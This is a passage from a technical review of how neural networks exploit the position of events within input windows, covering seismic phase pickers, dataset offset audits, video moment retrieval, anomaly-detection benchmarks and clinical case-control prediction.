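Here A is the signal's largest amplitude, f_max its highest frequency and f_s the sampling rate. Pooling does little harm to a smooth, densely sampled signal, but each pooling step lowers f_s for the next one, so the guarantee weakens with depth. In the heart-rate network, reusing earlier results for overlapping windows gave a mean error of 4.42 beats per minute when the windows moved in step with the pooling, and 6.73 when they didn't.

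Aliasing reveals less about position than padding does, because its pattern repeats. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy on images recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling step. PhaseNet has four stages that each keep one sample in four, so its pattern repeats every 256 samples, or 2.56 seconds. The network therefore can't use aliasing alone to distinguish an arrival at 10 seconds from one at 12.56. But if P is always at 30 seconds, the network trains on only one alignment between the arrival and its sampling grid. Jitter spread evenly over 2.56 seconds would cover every alignment.

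A recurrent layer reads the window one sample at a time and updates an internal state, which normally starts from the same value in every window. If one component of the state grows by a fixed amount at each step, it records the time since the window began. A second layer that reads the window backwards can record the time to the end. This method needs no padding and works at any distance from the edges.

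**Attention.** An attention layer computes each output as a weighted mix of values from all over the window, with weights that depend on how well the values match. On its own it ignores order, so shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore often add a positional encoding, a distinct set of numbers for each position, which gives the network the information a positional shortcut needs. Even without the encoding, earlier padded or recurrent layers may supply that information.

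**Normalisation.** Zhu and Beroza divide each channel by its standard deviation over the window. Suppose the noise before an arrival is negligible and steady shaking of standard deviation s lasts from the offset o to the end of a window of length W. The standard deviation of the whole window is then s√(1 − o/W), and after division the shaking has a standard deviation of

1 / √(1 − o/W)

In a 30-second window, the normalized amplitude is 1.1 for an arrival at 5 seconds and 2.4 for one at 25 seconds. A network that sees only a few seconds around the arrival could estimate the offset from this amplitude. Real shaking fades, and if the whole earthquake fits in the window, its energy is the same at every offset, so the amplitude no longer indicates the offset. The effect is strongest for long signals in short windows.

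### PhaseNet and EQTransformer

The pickers PhaseNet and EQTransformer differ greatly in how much of the window each output can use. PhaseNet takes 30 seconds of data, but Münchmeyer and colleagues put its effective receptive field at about 4 seconds and note that it has no "global" connections. EQTransformer takes 60 seconds and combines convolutions with recurrent and attention layers, so any output can depend on the entire window.

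If PhaseNet's 4 seconds are centred on each output, only outputs within about 2 seconds of an edge can respond strongly to the padding. In the middle 26 seconds, PhaseNet has little to distinguish an arrival at 10 seconds from one at 20. It could learn that arrivals are rare at the edges, but it could hardly learn that they cluster in the first half of the window. The clustering that remained after Myren and colleagues' random windowing should therefore affect PhaseNet, which they used, less than it would affect EQTransformer.

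The effective receptive field includes only the inputs with appreciable influence, so the full receptive field can be longer. With the seven-point filters and steps of four that Zhu and Beroza describe, the four downsampling steps alone span 511 samples, or 5.1 seconds. One more seven-point filter at the deepest level, where neighbouring values are 256 samples apart, would add another 15.4 seconds. Training on tightly clustered offsets could in principle strengthen the weak influence of more distant inputs. Normalisation bypasses the receptive field altogether.

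Research on PhaseNet's errors suggests that they depend on the waveform rather than on position in the window. In *Recovering Sub-Threshold S-Wave Arrivals*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked the network's predictions during training and found that weak S picks drifted towards the next sharp jump in amplitude. However, one of their experiments leaves some doubt. When they trained the network only to produce outputs that looked like real labels, without requiring them to match the particular seismogram, it gave stereotyped predictions regardless of the input. Huang and colleagues did not examine whether the peaks in those predictions also fell at fixed places in the window. If they did, PhaseNet must have had usable information about position.

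EQTransformer can learn a timing rule for the whole window because its recurrent layers can track distance from the window's edges and its attention layers can carry that information to any position. We would expect such a network to score very well on NEIC, where every pick is at the same place in the window, and its score there is exceptional. However, that score can't show which component supplied the position.

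### What the corrections cost

For a picker, the most direct remedy for padding is to replace the zeros with recorded signal. *Don't Think It Twice* extends each training window backwards by at least the receptive field and discards the outputs for the extension. After retraining this way, the heart-rate network's mean error fell from 3.84 to 3.36 beats per minute, although some of the gain may have come from the additional signal. PhaseNet would need about 2 extra seconds on each side to cover its effective receptive field. The method can't work for EQTransformer, because its outputs depend on input all the way to the edges of any window it is given.

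Discarding the outermost outputs is simpler still. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared ways of filling the edges when sharpening images, and found that cropping the output evened out their differences in error. Circular padding is riskier because it joins the end of the window to the beginning, much as a cyclic shift does. Full padding made Kayhan and van Gemert's classifiers insensitive to position and slowed the training of one large network by 15%. It also raised that network's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with only 50 training pictures per class. But their classifiers pool over the whole image, whereas a picker's outputs near the edges would still depend on zeros.

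Blurring the signal before each downsampling step can reduce aliasing, and developers have also tried this in seismic pickers. In Kayhan and van Gemert's tests with shifted images, ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.7% with blurring alone, 85.7% with full padding alone, and 86.9% with both, so neither method substitutes for the other.

An adaptive polyphase sampling layer halves a signal by splitting it into its odd and even samples and keeping whichever set has more energy, as described in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026). Shifting the signal by one sample swaps the two sets, but the layer still picks the same values. *Doppler Invariant CNN for Signal Classification* (2025) applies this method to radio signals that shift along the frequency axis. Such shifts considerably reduced an ordinary network's accuracy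 on four signal types. In that setting, the method works best when the input length is divisible by the downsampling step at every layer.

The normalisation clue is easy to remove. Multiplying each normalised window by a random factor makes the absolute amplitude uninformative but preserves the contrast between noise and shaking.

Limiting the receptive field can also remove real information. At the Ridgecrest station, S came six seconds after P, so an output with a 4-second field can't use the P wave to help identify the S wave. This seems to matter little for nearby earthquakes. In Münchmeyer and colleagues' benchmark, PhaseNet and a classifier with a 4-second input were among the three best models, and EQTransformer had only a small advantage, on distant earthquakes. The models differ in many other ways, so the benchmark gives only a rough estimate of how much a longer field helps.

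Removing position information can hurt a network's performance on photographs, where position is real evidence (the sky, for example, is usually at the top). When Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 without padding to label every pixel of a photograph, its score fell from 23.1% to 12.3%, though part of the drop may have come from the network's internal maps, which shrink without padding. A seismic picker loses no valid evidence when it loses absolute position, provided that it keeps the order of the P and S arrivals and the time between them. Relative positional encodings preserve this information because they give attention layers only the distance between two samples. A model that predicts a pump failure needs the distance to the end of its window, so its designer should remove only the distance from the start.

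## Where labelled events sit in published datasets

A network that can detect position benefits from that ability only if the events in its training data are at predictable positions. Anyone can check whether they are without training a model, since most earthquake datasets list the arrival times for every trace.

### Earthquake datasets

Michelini, Cianetti and colleagues (2021) describe the Italian dataset *INSTANCE*, which has about 1.16 million earthquake traces, each 120 seconds long at 100 samples a second. They chose that length because the S wave arrives 75 to 80 seconds after the P wave at stations 600 km away, and they wanted about 20 seconds of recording on either side. They started each trace a random 15 to 20 seconds before P, so P is between samples 1,500 and 2,000 of 12,000 in the great majority of traces. P can be later than this because the archive's file format sometimes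 makes a trace start earlier than requested, and it can be earlier when data before P are missing.

This random lead time is a form of jitter, but it spreads P arrivals over only about 4% of the trace. *Seismic Phase Picking* gives a much wider range for INSTANCE, samples 1,000 to 6,000, because it counts P and S arrivals together, and the delay between them grows with distance. Myren and colleagues' remark that P usually arrives in the first 15 seconds doesn't fit the INSTANCE rule either. It may describe mainly their STEAD traces, or traces they had already trimmed.

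When traces start 15 to 20 seconds before the P arrival, random windowing can place P anywhere in the window for every trace only if the window is no longer than 15 seconds. If PhaseNet's 30-second windows have to contain P, it can fall anywhere from the start of the window up to its position in the stored trace, but never in the last ten seconds. Always guessing the best single position then gives a mean error of about 4.4 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds if P were spread evenly across the window.

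STEAD's traces are shorter, at 60 seconds or 6,000 samples (*Exploring Challenges in Deep Learning of Single-Station Ground Motion Records*, 2024). The P arrivals cluster in the first quarter of the trace. If they were spread evenly over those 15 seconds, always guessing the midpoint would give a mean absolute error of 3.75 seconds. The exact distribution is easy to compute from the metadata in Mousavi's repository for the dataset, which include the P and S sample numbers of each trace.

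*EPick* (2021) describes a picker that takes whole STEAD traces as input. Unlike several earlier groups, its developers chose not to shift the arrivals in time. They also tested it on 25,000 STEAD waveforms, so a rule based on the stored arrival positions would have worked equally well in training and testing.

Selecting traces can make positions even more predictable. *Exploring Challenges in Deep Learning of Single-Station Ground Motion Records* uses a subset of STEAD that excludes earthquakes more than 110 km from the station. The S wave falls behind the P wave by roughly one second for every 8 km of distance, so in this subset it arrives at most about 14 seconds after P.

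Some older datasets have very little recording before the arrival. Münchmeyer and colleagues left NEIC and Iquique out of their detection test because neither dataset had noise examples or enough signal before the arrival to use as noise.

For newer datasets, the cutting rule is often hard to find. SeisBench's *Benchmark Datasets* has more than 20 entries, including one for PiSDL, a collection of 142,001 recordings of mostly human-induced earthquakes published in 2025, but only the entry for EQSDenoiser, a Swiss dataset for training networks to remove noise, specifies where the event is. EQSDenoiser's earthquake traces have 18,000 samples, with the event starting around sample 6,000. The event's position is nearly fixed, but each trace has about 60 seconds of recording before it and 120 after, so random windows of up to about 60 seconds can have the event at any position. The noise traces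 have only 8,000 samples, so the code that cuts the windows has to keep trace edges and padding from revealing the class.

Training code can also make the offset distribution depend on the type of earthquake. In *Picking Regional Seismic Phase Arrival Times with Deep Learning*, Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025) trained a network on five-minute traces of earthquakes up to 20 degrees away. When S came within 100 seconds of P, they used two or three copies of the earthquake, or combined several earthquakes with random shifts. When the delay was longer, under their basic rule, they left the trace and its labels unchanged. The nearer earthquakes therefore appear at many positions in training, but the most distant ones may still be where the curators put them.

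Another option is to publish annotations for an uncut recording, as SeismicX-Cont, a 14-day data product, seems to do. An arrival has no event offset until a user cuts a window, so the user can choose the offset distribution.

### The position-only baseline as an algorithm

A histogram shows that offsets are clustered, but not how much the clustering is worth on a particular benchmark. The position-only baseline measures this in four steps:

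1. Cut the training windows exactly as the model will receive them, and build a histogram of their event offsets.
2. Choose the answer that scores best on those offsets under the benchmark's own metric. For mean absolute error this is the median. For the share of picks within half a second, it is the middle of the one-second interval with the most events.
3. Give that answer for every test window, without using the signal.
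4. Score it with the benchmark's evaluation code, alongside the model and a guess drawn evenly from the whole window.

The baseline should predict the single best position for every window, because a random draw from the histogram understates how accurately position alone can locate events. If offsets are spread evenly over a width w, the mean absolute error is w/3 for a random draw and w/4 for the median.

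If every INSTANCE trace followed the 15-to-20-second rule, a constant guess of 17.5 seconds would have a mean error of 1.25 seconds and would fall within half a second of the analyst's pick on 20% of traces. *Seismic Phase Picking* tested a conventional picker on 1,000 INSTANCE traces and also tested EQTransformer, which had not been trained on INSTANCE. The table compares their P picks with the constant guess.

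| Method | Picks within 0.5 s | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess of 17.5 s (calculated) | 20% | 1.44 s |
| Conventional picker | 71% | 8.84 s |
| EQTransformer | 76% | 4.18 s |

The guess that ignores the seismogram has a lower standard deviation of error than either picker because it can't be wrong by more than 2.5 seconds. The pickers occasionally choose a time far from the arrival, and a few such errors dominate the standard deviation. The share of picks within half a second of the arrival gives a much more sensible ranking. A baseline can therefore reveal a problem with the metric as well as the data.

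### Blind baselines in video moment retrieval

The best-known use of such baselines is in video moment retrieval, where a model receives a video and a sentence, such as "person pouring coffee into a cup", and has to give the start and end of the matching moment. The usual score is the percentage of queries for which the model's first answer overlaps the annotated moment by more than a set threshold. Overlap is the time the two intervals share divided by the total time they cover together.

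Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, examined two standard datasets. Charades-STA consists of short videos of crowd workers acting out scripts at home. Its labelled moments tend to start at the beginning of the video and last about a fifth of its length. For ActivityNet Captions, annotators wrote a paragraph about the whole of each YouTube video, then marked the part of the video that each sentence described. Many of these moments also start at the beginning of the video.

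Otani and colleagues built three blind baselines, which don't use the video. The simplest samples 100 intervals from the training distribution and predicts the most probable one. The second does the same but uses a separate distribution for each of the 50 most common verbs, because "open" tends to come early in Charades-STA and "leave" tends to come late. The third, Blind-TAN, is a version of 2D-TAN, a leading network, trained only on the sentences and moment times.

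With an overlap threshold of 0.5, guesses drawn uniformly at random scored 10.77% on Charades-STA and 13.57% on ActivityNet Captions. The verb baseline beat several published deep networks on Charades-STA, and Blind-TAN came close to the best published score on ActivityNet Captions. Otani and colleagues then collected five new annotations per query for a sample of each dataset and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them. Under this test, the verb baseline scored 36.5% on Charades-STA and 33.5% on ActivityNet Captions. The better of the two networks they tested scored about 60% on each dataset, and people scored 83.3% on Charades-STA and 72.4% on ActivityNet Captions.

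These baselines show what a model could achieve without the video, so Otani and colleagues tested whether the networks used it. They cut each test video into short segments and shuffled them, which moves the target but leaves the query unchanged. 2D-TAN's scores hardly changed on either dataset, and on ActivityNet Captions 67.9% of its answers stayed exactly the same. Another network, SCDM, lost much of its score on Charades-STA but almost none on ActivityNet Captions.

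Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, changed the test positions instead. They pooled the training and test data, estimated how common each moment's start and end times were, and set aside roughly the rarest 20% of moments as a new test set. If a video had moments on both sides of the split, they moved them all to one side. A second, smaller test set kept the training distribution. On ActivityNet Captions, with an overlap threshold of 0.7, their position-only baseline scored 13.6% on the familiar positions and 0.1% on the rare ones.

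The next table gives results for some of the eight published models tested. The scores include a discount that Yuan and colleagues introduced, which reduces the credit for a match in proportion to the errors in its start and end times.

| Model | Charades, familiar positions | Charades, rare positions | ActivityNet, familiar positions | ActivityNet, rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 9.3% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
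| CTRL | 11.9% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| SCDM | 30.8% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 9.3% |
| 2D-TAN | 25.0% | 11.8% | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| DRN | 26.7% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 14.3% |

CTRL slides a window along the video and compares each candidate with the sentence separately, so it has little access to position. Its score on Charades didn't fall. On ActivityNet, though, it ranked well below a baseline that ignores both video and sentence on the familiar test set. The other three networks in the table use the whole video, and all lost a substantial part of their scores.

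Yuan and colleagues conclude that existing methods only fit the annotation biases, which seems too strong. DRN scored 14.3% where the position-only baseline scored 0.1%, so it must have learned something besides the overall distribution of moments. It could have learned to recognise the described action, or to guess the moment's position from words in the sentence. A query-only baseline like Blind-TAN would have helped separate these explanations, but they didn't run one on the new split. Position also may not explain the whole drop, because the rare moments differ in length too. On ActivityNet, for instance, the rare-position test set excludes moments longer than half the video.

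These results concern networks from 2020 and earlier. *A Survey on Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) lists the annotation bias among the field's main limitations, and *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2022) keeps the re-split test sets and adds a method for reducing the bias in the model. *Beyond Caption-Based Queries for Video Moment Retrieval* (2026) criticises the benchmarks for a different problem, which redistributing the moments doesn't correct. Annotators write the queries after watching the video, so their descriptions are more detailed than those of a user searching for something.

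### Offsets in evaluation windows

A benchmark can add its own regularities when it cuts test windows. SeisBench (2021) archived the code for Münchmeyer and colleagues' benchmark as pick-benchmark. A later project based on that code, *initial commit with the pipeline for training and evaluating seisbench models*, includes a script that chooses the evaluation windows. The picking task uses 10-second windows, but PhaseNet and EQTransformer need longer inputs. According to the script's notes, models may therefore use the recording around each window, but this must not introduce bias, for example by always centring the input on the pick.

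For picking, the script places the window at random, with the arrival at least half a second from either edge. If nothing else restricts the window, the best constant guess of the arrival's position in it has a mean error of 2.25 seconds.

However, the window must also exclude every other labelled arrival, with a margin of half a second. In the Ridgecrest record, S comes six seconds after P. A window for P has to end before S, so P is always between 4.5 and 9.5 seconds into it. A window for S has to start after P, which puts S between 0.5 and 5.5 seconds. With these ranges, a rule that labels every arrival after five seconds P and every earlier one S would be right 90% of the time. The effect disappears when the delay reaches about ten seconds, so it is limited to stations within roughly 80 km of the earthquake.

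This probably did not distort the published benchmark much, because Münchmeyer and colleagues cut their training windows by a different rule. It would matter much more if someone also trained a classifier on windows from this script. A histogram that combines all arrivals could easily hide the problem, because the late P arrivals and early S arrivals partly offset each other.

### How to audit a dataset

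An audit should start from the windows the model receives after all cropping, padding and augmentation, because these steps may move events from their stored positions. For each window, the auditor records the event offset, the class, the source of the recording and whether the window is in the training, validation or test set. Where events may cluster near the end of a series, as anomalies do in some benchmarks, the auditor should also record the event's distance from the end.

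The next step is to draw separate histograms by class, source and split. Suppose one seismic network always puts P at 10 seconds and another always puts it at 50. If they contribute equally, the best constant guess for the pooled data has a mean error of 20 seconds, but a model that identifies the network from its background noise can place P exactly every time. The pooled error hides this shortcut, so the auditor should score one baseline for the whole dataset and another that uses the source, much as Otani and colleagues did with verbs. For a classification task, the corresponding baseline predicts the most common class at each event position.

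Comparing where events fall in the training and test sets shows whether the test set could expose a positional shortcut. Yuan and colleagues found almost identical distributions in the original training and test sets of both video datasets, so those test sets could not expose one.

Finally, the auditor compares the training offsets with those expected in use. Suppose a network trains on the first 60 seconds of each INSTANCE trace and then runs on successive windows of continuous recordings. P arrivals will be spread about evenly over the 60 seconds, and the mean error of the constant guess rises from 1.25 to 17.6 seconds. If a trigger instead places P where it was in training, the error stays at 1.25 seconds.

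A dataset audit can't show whether a particular model used event position as a cue. SCDM and 2D-TAN were both evaluated on Charades-STA, where the labelled moments cluster in position. Shuffling the video greatly reduced SCDM's score but barely affected 2D-TAN's, which suggests that 2D-TAN relied more on position. A high score from a position-only baseline is a reason to test the model, but a model that beats the baseline may still rely on position when the signal is weak. A low baseline score doesn't rule out a landmark, such as a splice, that a model could use to locate the event.

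### Unlabelled earthquakes

Cutting the windows again to correct clustered offsets assumes that the labels are complete. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, checked 8.6 million examples from eight datasets by comparing the labels with the combined output of PhaseNet and EQTransformer. The most common error, an extra earthquake without a label, appeared in 7.98% of INSTANCE's earthquake traces, 6.12% of the California dataset's and 0.01% of STEAD's. They attribute STEAD's low rate to careful quality control, and its shorter traces also leave less room for a second earthquake.

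The true rates are probably higher, because an earthquake counted only if both networks detected it, and PhaseNet reports many more arrivals than EQTransformer. The extra earthquakes came both before and after the labelled ones, at no consistent position.

Unlabelled earthquakes in the traces also train a network to rely on position. In INSTANCE, the labelled P arrivals are nearly all between 15 and 20 seconds, while the unlabelled ones can be anywhere in the trace. A clear P wave at 80 seconds is therefore almost certainly unlabelled, and the training loss penalises the network for detecting it. This trains the network to ignore earthquakes at that position, whereas without the unlabelled ones it would only lack examples there.

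Random windowing weakens the link between position and label, but some of the new windows will contain only an unlabelled earthquake and will be wrongly labelled as noise in the training set. Drawing negative examples from the separate noise traces doesn't fully avoid this problem, since 1.92% of the noise traces in INSTANCE also contain earthquakes.

Aguilar Suarez and Beroza published a list of the faulty examples so that users can leave them out. Doing so removes many examples from intense aftershock sequences, where it matters most that a picker can handle earthquakes in quick succession. Users could keep those examples by labelling the extra arrivals, but if PhaseNet and EQTransformer supply the labels, the new model may learn to miss the same kinds of arrivals, including any they miss because of position in the window.

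The list also covers only the recording already in the datasets. To give 60-second windows full coverage in INSTANCE, a curator would have to add 40 to 45 seconds before each stored trace. Michelini and colleagues chose most of their smaller earthquakes to be more than 120 seconds apart in the catalogue, so that each trace would contain only one. A longer trace may include a neighbouring earthquake. The catalogue can supply labels for the earthquakes it contains, but someone has to search the added recording for the rest.

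## Windows that end at the event: machine failures, accidents and clinical outcomes

A seismometer keeps running after an earthquake, so a curator can choose how much recording to keep on either side of the arrival. Many other recordings stop when the event happens. A pump's log ends when the pump breaks down, and a study of heart attacks may follow each patient's history only up to the attack. In the notation used for random windowing, the event's time a then equals the trace length L, and every window that contains the event ends with it. Drawing windows at random can't change this, because the recording has no data after the event.

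### Run-to-failure bias

Anomaly detection algorithms have to mark the unusual parts of a series. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found that many anomalies in the benchmarks from Yahoo's web traffic and NASA's spacecraft telemetry come towards the end of the test series. They called this run-to-failure bias and attributed it to the fact that many real systems run until they fail, which leaves no data after the last anomaly. This explanation suits machines such as pumps better than web traffic, and someone may have saved the Yahoo series soon after an incident.

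Their evidence is a plot of anomaly positions in A1, the part of the Yahoo archive with 67 real series. The plot shows only the last anomaly in each series, which somewhat exaggerates the clustering near the end. On average, the last of two randomly placed anomalies falls two thirds of the way through a series, and the last of three falls three quarters of the way through. The last anomaly is still the right one to plot for judging a rule that always points to the end.

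Wu and Keogh point out that always marking the final point of a series would often be correct. How often depends on the scoring. In a series of 1,000 points, say an answer counts as correct if it is within 50 points of the anomaly. If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, marking the last point is correct 5% of the time, and always marking the best single position is correct 10% of the time. If half the anomalies are spread over the last 100 points, those figures rise to 25% and at least 50%.

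A scoring rule called point adjustment makes the last point even more valuable. It credits an algorithm with finding a whole anomalous stretch if the algorithm flags any point in it (Lyu, 2026, *Did We Actually Fix It?*). If the last 100 points of a series are anomalous and an algorithm flags only the final one, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalous points found (here 1%), is 0.02 without point adjustment and a perfect 1 with it.

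Published detectors may have got their Yahoo scores without relying on position. Wu and Keogh also solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series with a single line of code each, mostly by looking for sudden jumps, so a detector could score well using simple checks on the signal. They tuned the numbers in that line to each series, an advantage that a detector with fixed settings wouldn't have. We can't tell from a Yahoo score whether a detector uses such simple checks or favours the end of the series.

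### Whether normal-then-anomalous is a fair assumption

Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, partly defend such data. They prefer the name "nominal-to-anomaly bias", since not every anomaly is a failure. They suggest that the bias may be intrinsic to the task because a system is more likely to work normally and then fail than the other way round, although they add that this depends on the application. Their table of flaws in public datasets has no column for this bias.

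Failure does come last in a machine's run, but an algorithm that labels the last point relies on where the file ends. That works only if the recordings it is used on also end because something failed. An engineer who takes the log from a broken machine to find out when the fault began has such a recording, so a model can reasonably favor points near the end.

When a model monitors a running machine, the newest sample is always the last one, so its position doesn't indicate a failure. Suppose a pump reports once a minute and fails after 100 days, or 144,000 samples. On the complete log, a rule that flags the last point gives one alarm, which is correct. Applied live, the same rule gives an alarm every minute, including 143,999 before the failure.

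Some systems recover after an anomaly, so the anomaly doesn't always come last. Correia and colleagues describe components that run at reduced capacity for a while and then return to normal, and in one NASA series that Wu and Keogh examined, the signal freezes for a time and then resumes. A detector for such a system needs training examples of normal operation after an anomaly. Without them, it could learn that everything after the first disturbance is anomalous.

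Elapsed time can be real evidence of an approaching failure. Pumps wear out, so old pumps are more likely to fail than new ones, and a model that knows a pump's age should use it. Position in the file is a good substitute for age only if the file begins when the pump was installed. If the file begins when someone switched on the logging, the model learns how long before a failure maintenance staff tend to start recording.

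### What later benchmarks do about it

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning the Yahoo and NASA data and published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. They created some anomalies and inserted them at random places. In a recording of a person walking over a force plate, for example, they replaced a randomly chosen right-foot step with a left-foot step. Other anomalies are natural and remain where they occurred. Each file name gives the end of the training data and the start and end of the anomaly, so anyone can check the positions without plotting the data.

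A user can reintroduce the regularity by cropping the series. Lyu tested whether detectors with no skill could score well on the archive under newer scoring rules. To save computing time, Lyu cut every series longer than 40,000 points to a 40,000-point window centred on the anomaly. On most of these windows, a detector could be correct by always guessing the middle, without using the data. The cropping didn't harm Lyu's comparison, because none of the detectors used position. The no-skill detectors produced noise, random walks, constant scores, and regular or randomly placed spikes. In a single run, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of series, but this doesn't show that a detector that always guesses the same place would also score poorly.

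In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. They list run-to-failure bias among the flaws of earlier data and give Yahoo as the example. Four annotators inspected the series and removed those with such flaws, but some series from Yahoo and from NASA's two collections remain. Annotators should notice a series that stops at a breakdown, but they are less likely to notice a bias that appears only across many series, because a late anomaly looks normal in any one of them. Liu and Paparrizos also cut some series into segments to keep the anomalies with reliable labels, and using labels to decide where to cut can create a new pattern in where anomalies fall.

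TSB-AD has another regularity by design. Each series begins with a training part that contains only normal data, followed by the test part, as *PaAno+* (2026) describes. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's protocol computes scores over the full series, including the training part. The first part of the scored data therefore never contains anomalies.

How much a detector can gain from this depends on the measure. Suppose the training part is 30% of each series and the anomalies are spread evenly over the rest. A score that rises with time then has an AUROC of about 0.65. (The AUROC is the probability that an anomalous point gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Average precision is much less affected. If 4.5% of points are anomalous, which is the average for the benchmark's main univariate set, the same score would raise average precision only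 from 4.5% to 6.4%. Liu and Paparrizos recommend a measure similar to average precision, which limits the effect. But a model that reconstructs its training data better than new data will give the training part lower anomaly scores, so it will gain some of this advantage even if it has no information about time. Scoring only the test part would remove the advantage.

More recent papers treat the matter as largely settled. *PaAno* (2026) calls the confinement of anomalies to the end of a series a structural flaw and adopts TSB-AD as the remedy. *Anlu* (October 2026) still reports results on 137 Yahoo series, the second-largest group in a comparison across ten datasets. Yahoo counts for only one of the ten when the ranks are averaged, so including it isn't an error in itself, but a fixed-position guess in the same table would show how informative the Yahoo results are.

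### Accidents in the last frames

Video has the same problem. In the dashcam accident dataset that Chan and colleagues published in 2016, each clip lasts five seconds. The accident comes in the last half second of the positive clips, and the negative clips contain no accident.

Elapsed time can't distinguish positive clips from negative ones, because it is the same in both. It can still affect the output of a model that estimates risk at every frame. Chan and colleagues trained their network with a loss that penalises errors on positive clips more heavily as the accident approaches, but weights all frames of negative clips equally. A model using only elapsed time would therefore minimise the loss by raising its risk estimate through the clip. With 620 positive clips and 1,130 negative ones, that estimate would rise from near zero at the start to about 35% at the end.

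A recurrent network that resets at the start of each clip can count frames, so it could learn this rise in risk. On the road, accidents don't reliably happen five seconds after the camera starts. Running a trained network on accident-free footage would show whether its predicted risk rises with the frame number alone. The dataset's users could also end the positive clips at random times before the accident. This would vary the time remaining, but the clips would still have been chosen because an accident was coming.

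### Counting back from a diagnosis

Medical researchers often choose patients by outcome. In a case-control study, they compare the earlier records of people who developed a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who didn't (the controls). To build a predictor, they may count back a fixed time from each diagnosis, say six months, and train a model to distinguish cases from controls by their records at that point.

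The event is now outside the window, but always at the same distance after its end. Placing such a window requires the date of the diagnosis, so the choice of window uses information from the future, even if every record inside it is from the past. A doctor seeing a patient who is still healthy couldn't place it, because the doctor doesn't know whether a diagnosis will come in six months, in three years or never.

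Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the resulting error temporal bias. They describe illness as a path from healthy to diseased, and the bias arises when a study samples that path unevenly. A model trained on data from six months before a heart attack may respond to signs that are present for a year beforehand. It will then predict an attack in six months for many patients whose attack is much further off. It may also miss patients at an earlier stage, who may not yet have any of the signs it learned.

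They demonstrated the second error with childbirth, whose timing is well understood. From American insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and address who didn't give birth that year. One kind of window held a month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. The other held the claims for January, whatever the date of the birth. They trained a recurrent network and a logistic regression, a much simpler model, under three designs:

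| Training windows | Test windows | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before birth | Three months before birth | Highest |
| Three months before birth | January | Collapses |
| January | January | Intermediate |

In the first design, all the mothers were about six months pregnant in the window, and their claims showed it. In January, most women who would give birth in October, November or December were not yet pregnant or had only just conceived. The models trained on the fixed interval confidently classed these women as controls. The models trained on January data were less certain, which is correct because January claims contain little information about a birth in November.

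The recurrent network did better than logistic regression in the first design but worse in the second. A developer who saw only the first result would have chosen the model that failed more badly in use. The failure has the same cause as a positional shortcut, a mismatch in event offsets between training and use, and a test set cut the same way as the training data wouldn't reveal it either. It isn't strictly a positional shortcut, though, because the models responded to genuine signs of pregnancy. Childbirth is also an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because few illnesses begin so abruptly.

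### Effects on medical findings

The same sampling can distort a study without a neural network. One large study measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people who had just arrived at hospital with a heart attack, and researchers later considered using the protein to predict attacks. Yuan and colleagues simulated measuring the same patients at random times on the way to the attack. When the protein rose gradually in the simulation, its association with heart attacks was only 17% to 64% as large as the study had reported. The association stayed close to the reported size only if the protein level jumped at the very start of the path to the attack and then stayed constant.

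Much of that reduction is built into the simulations, which start each patient at a lower, healthier level, so measuring earlier has to weaken the association. If the patients had high levels all their lives, which is plausible for a protein with a strong inherited component, the timing of the test would matter little. Yuan and colleagues answer this objection with hospital records of 7,128 people who had repeated tests. The standard deviation between one person's tests averaged 12.2 mg/dl, compared with a mean level of 49.4 mg/dl. This variation does not show that levels rise before an attack.

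Using real histories, Yuan and colleagues found that olive oil's apparent protection against heart attacks depended on how far back from the heart attack they looked. A Spanish study of olive oil consumption over the previous year had found fewer heart attacks among the heaviest consumers, but an Italian study covering two years had not. Yuan's team repeated both designs on records of nearly 100,000 American nurses. The one-year design reproduced the protective effect, while the two-year design gave a statistically significant result in only 41% of the simulated studies.

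### One hospital, four ways of cutting

In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) kept the same patients and changed only the model's prediction times. They used 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, 6.25% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every prediction used 12 hours of blood tests and vital signs.

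Lauritsen and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each of four versions of a sepsis prediction task. In the first version, the prediction time was exactly 12 hours before sepsis began, or a random time for patients who never developed it. In the second, the model predicted every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. The third was the same, except that predictions started only when a patient showed some organ dysfunction. In the fourth, the model made a prediction whenever staff did a routine check for deterioration. The table gives the AUROC for three of the versions.

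| Model | 12 hours before onset | Every six hours | At staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.735 |

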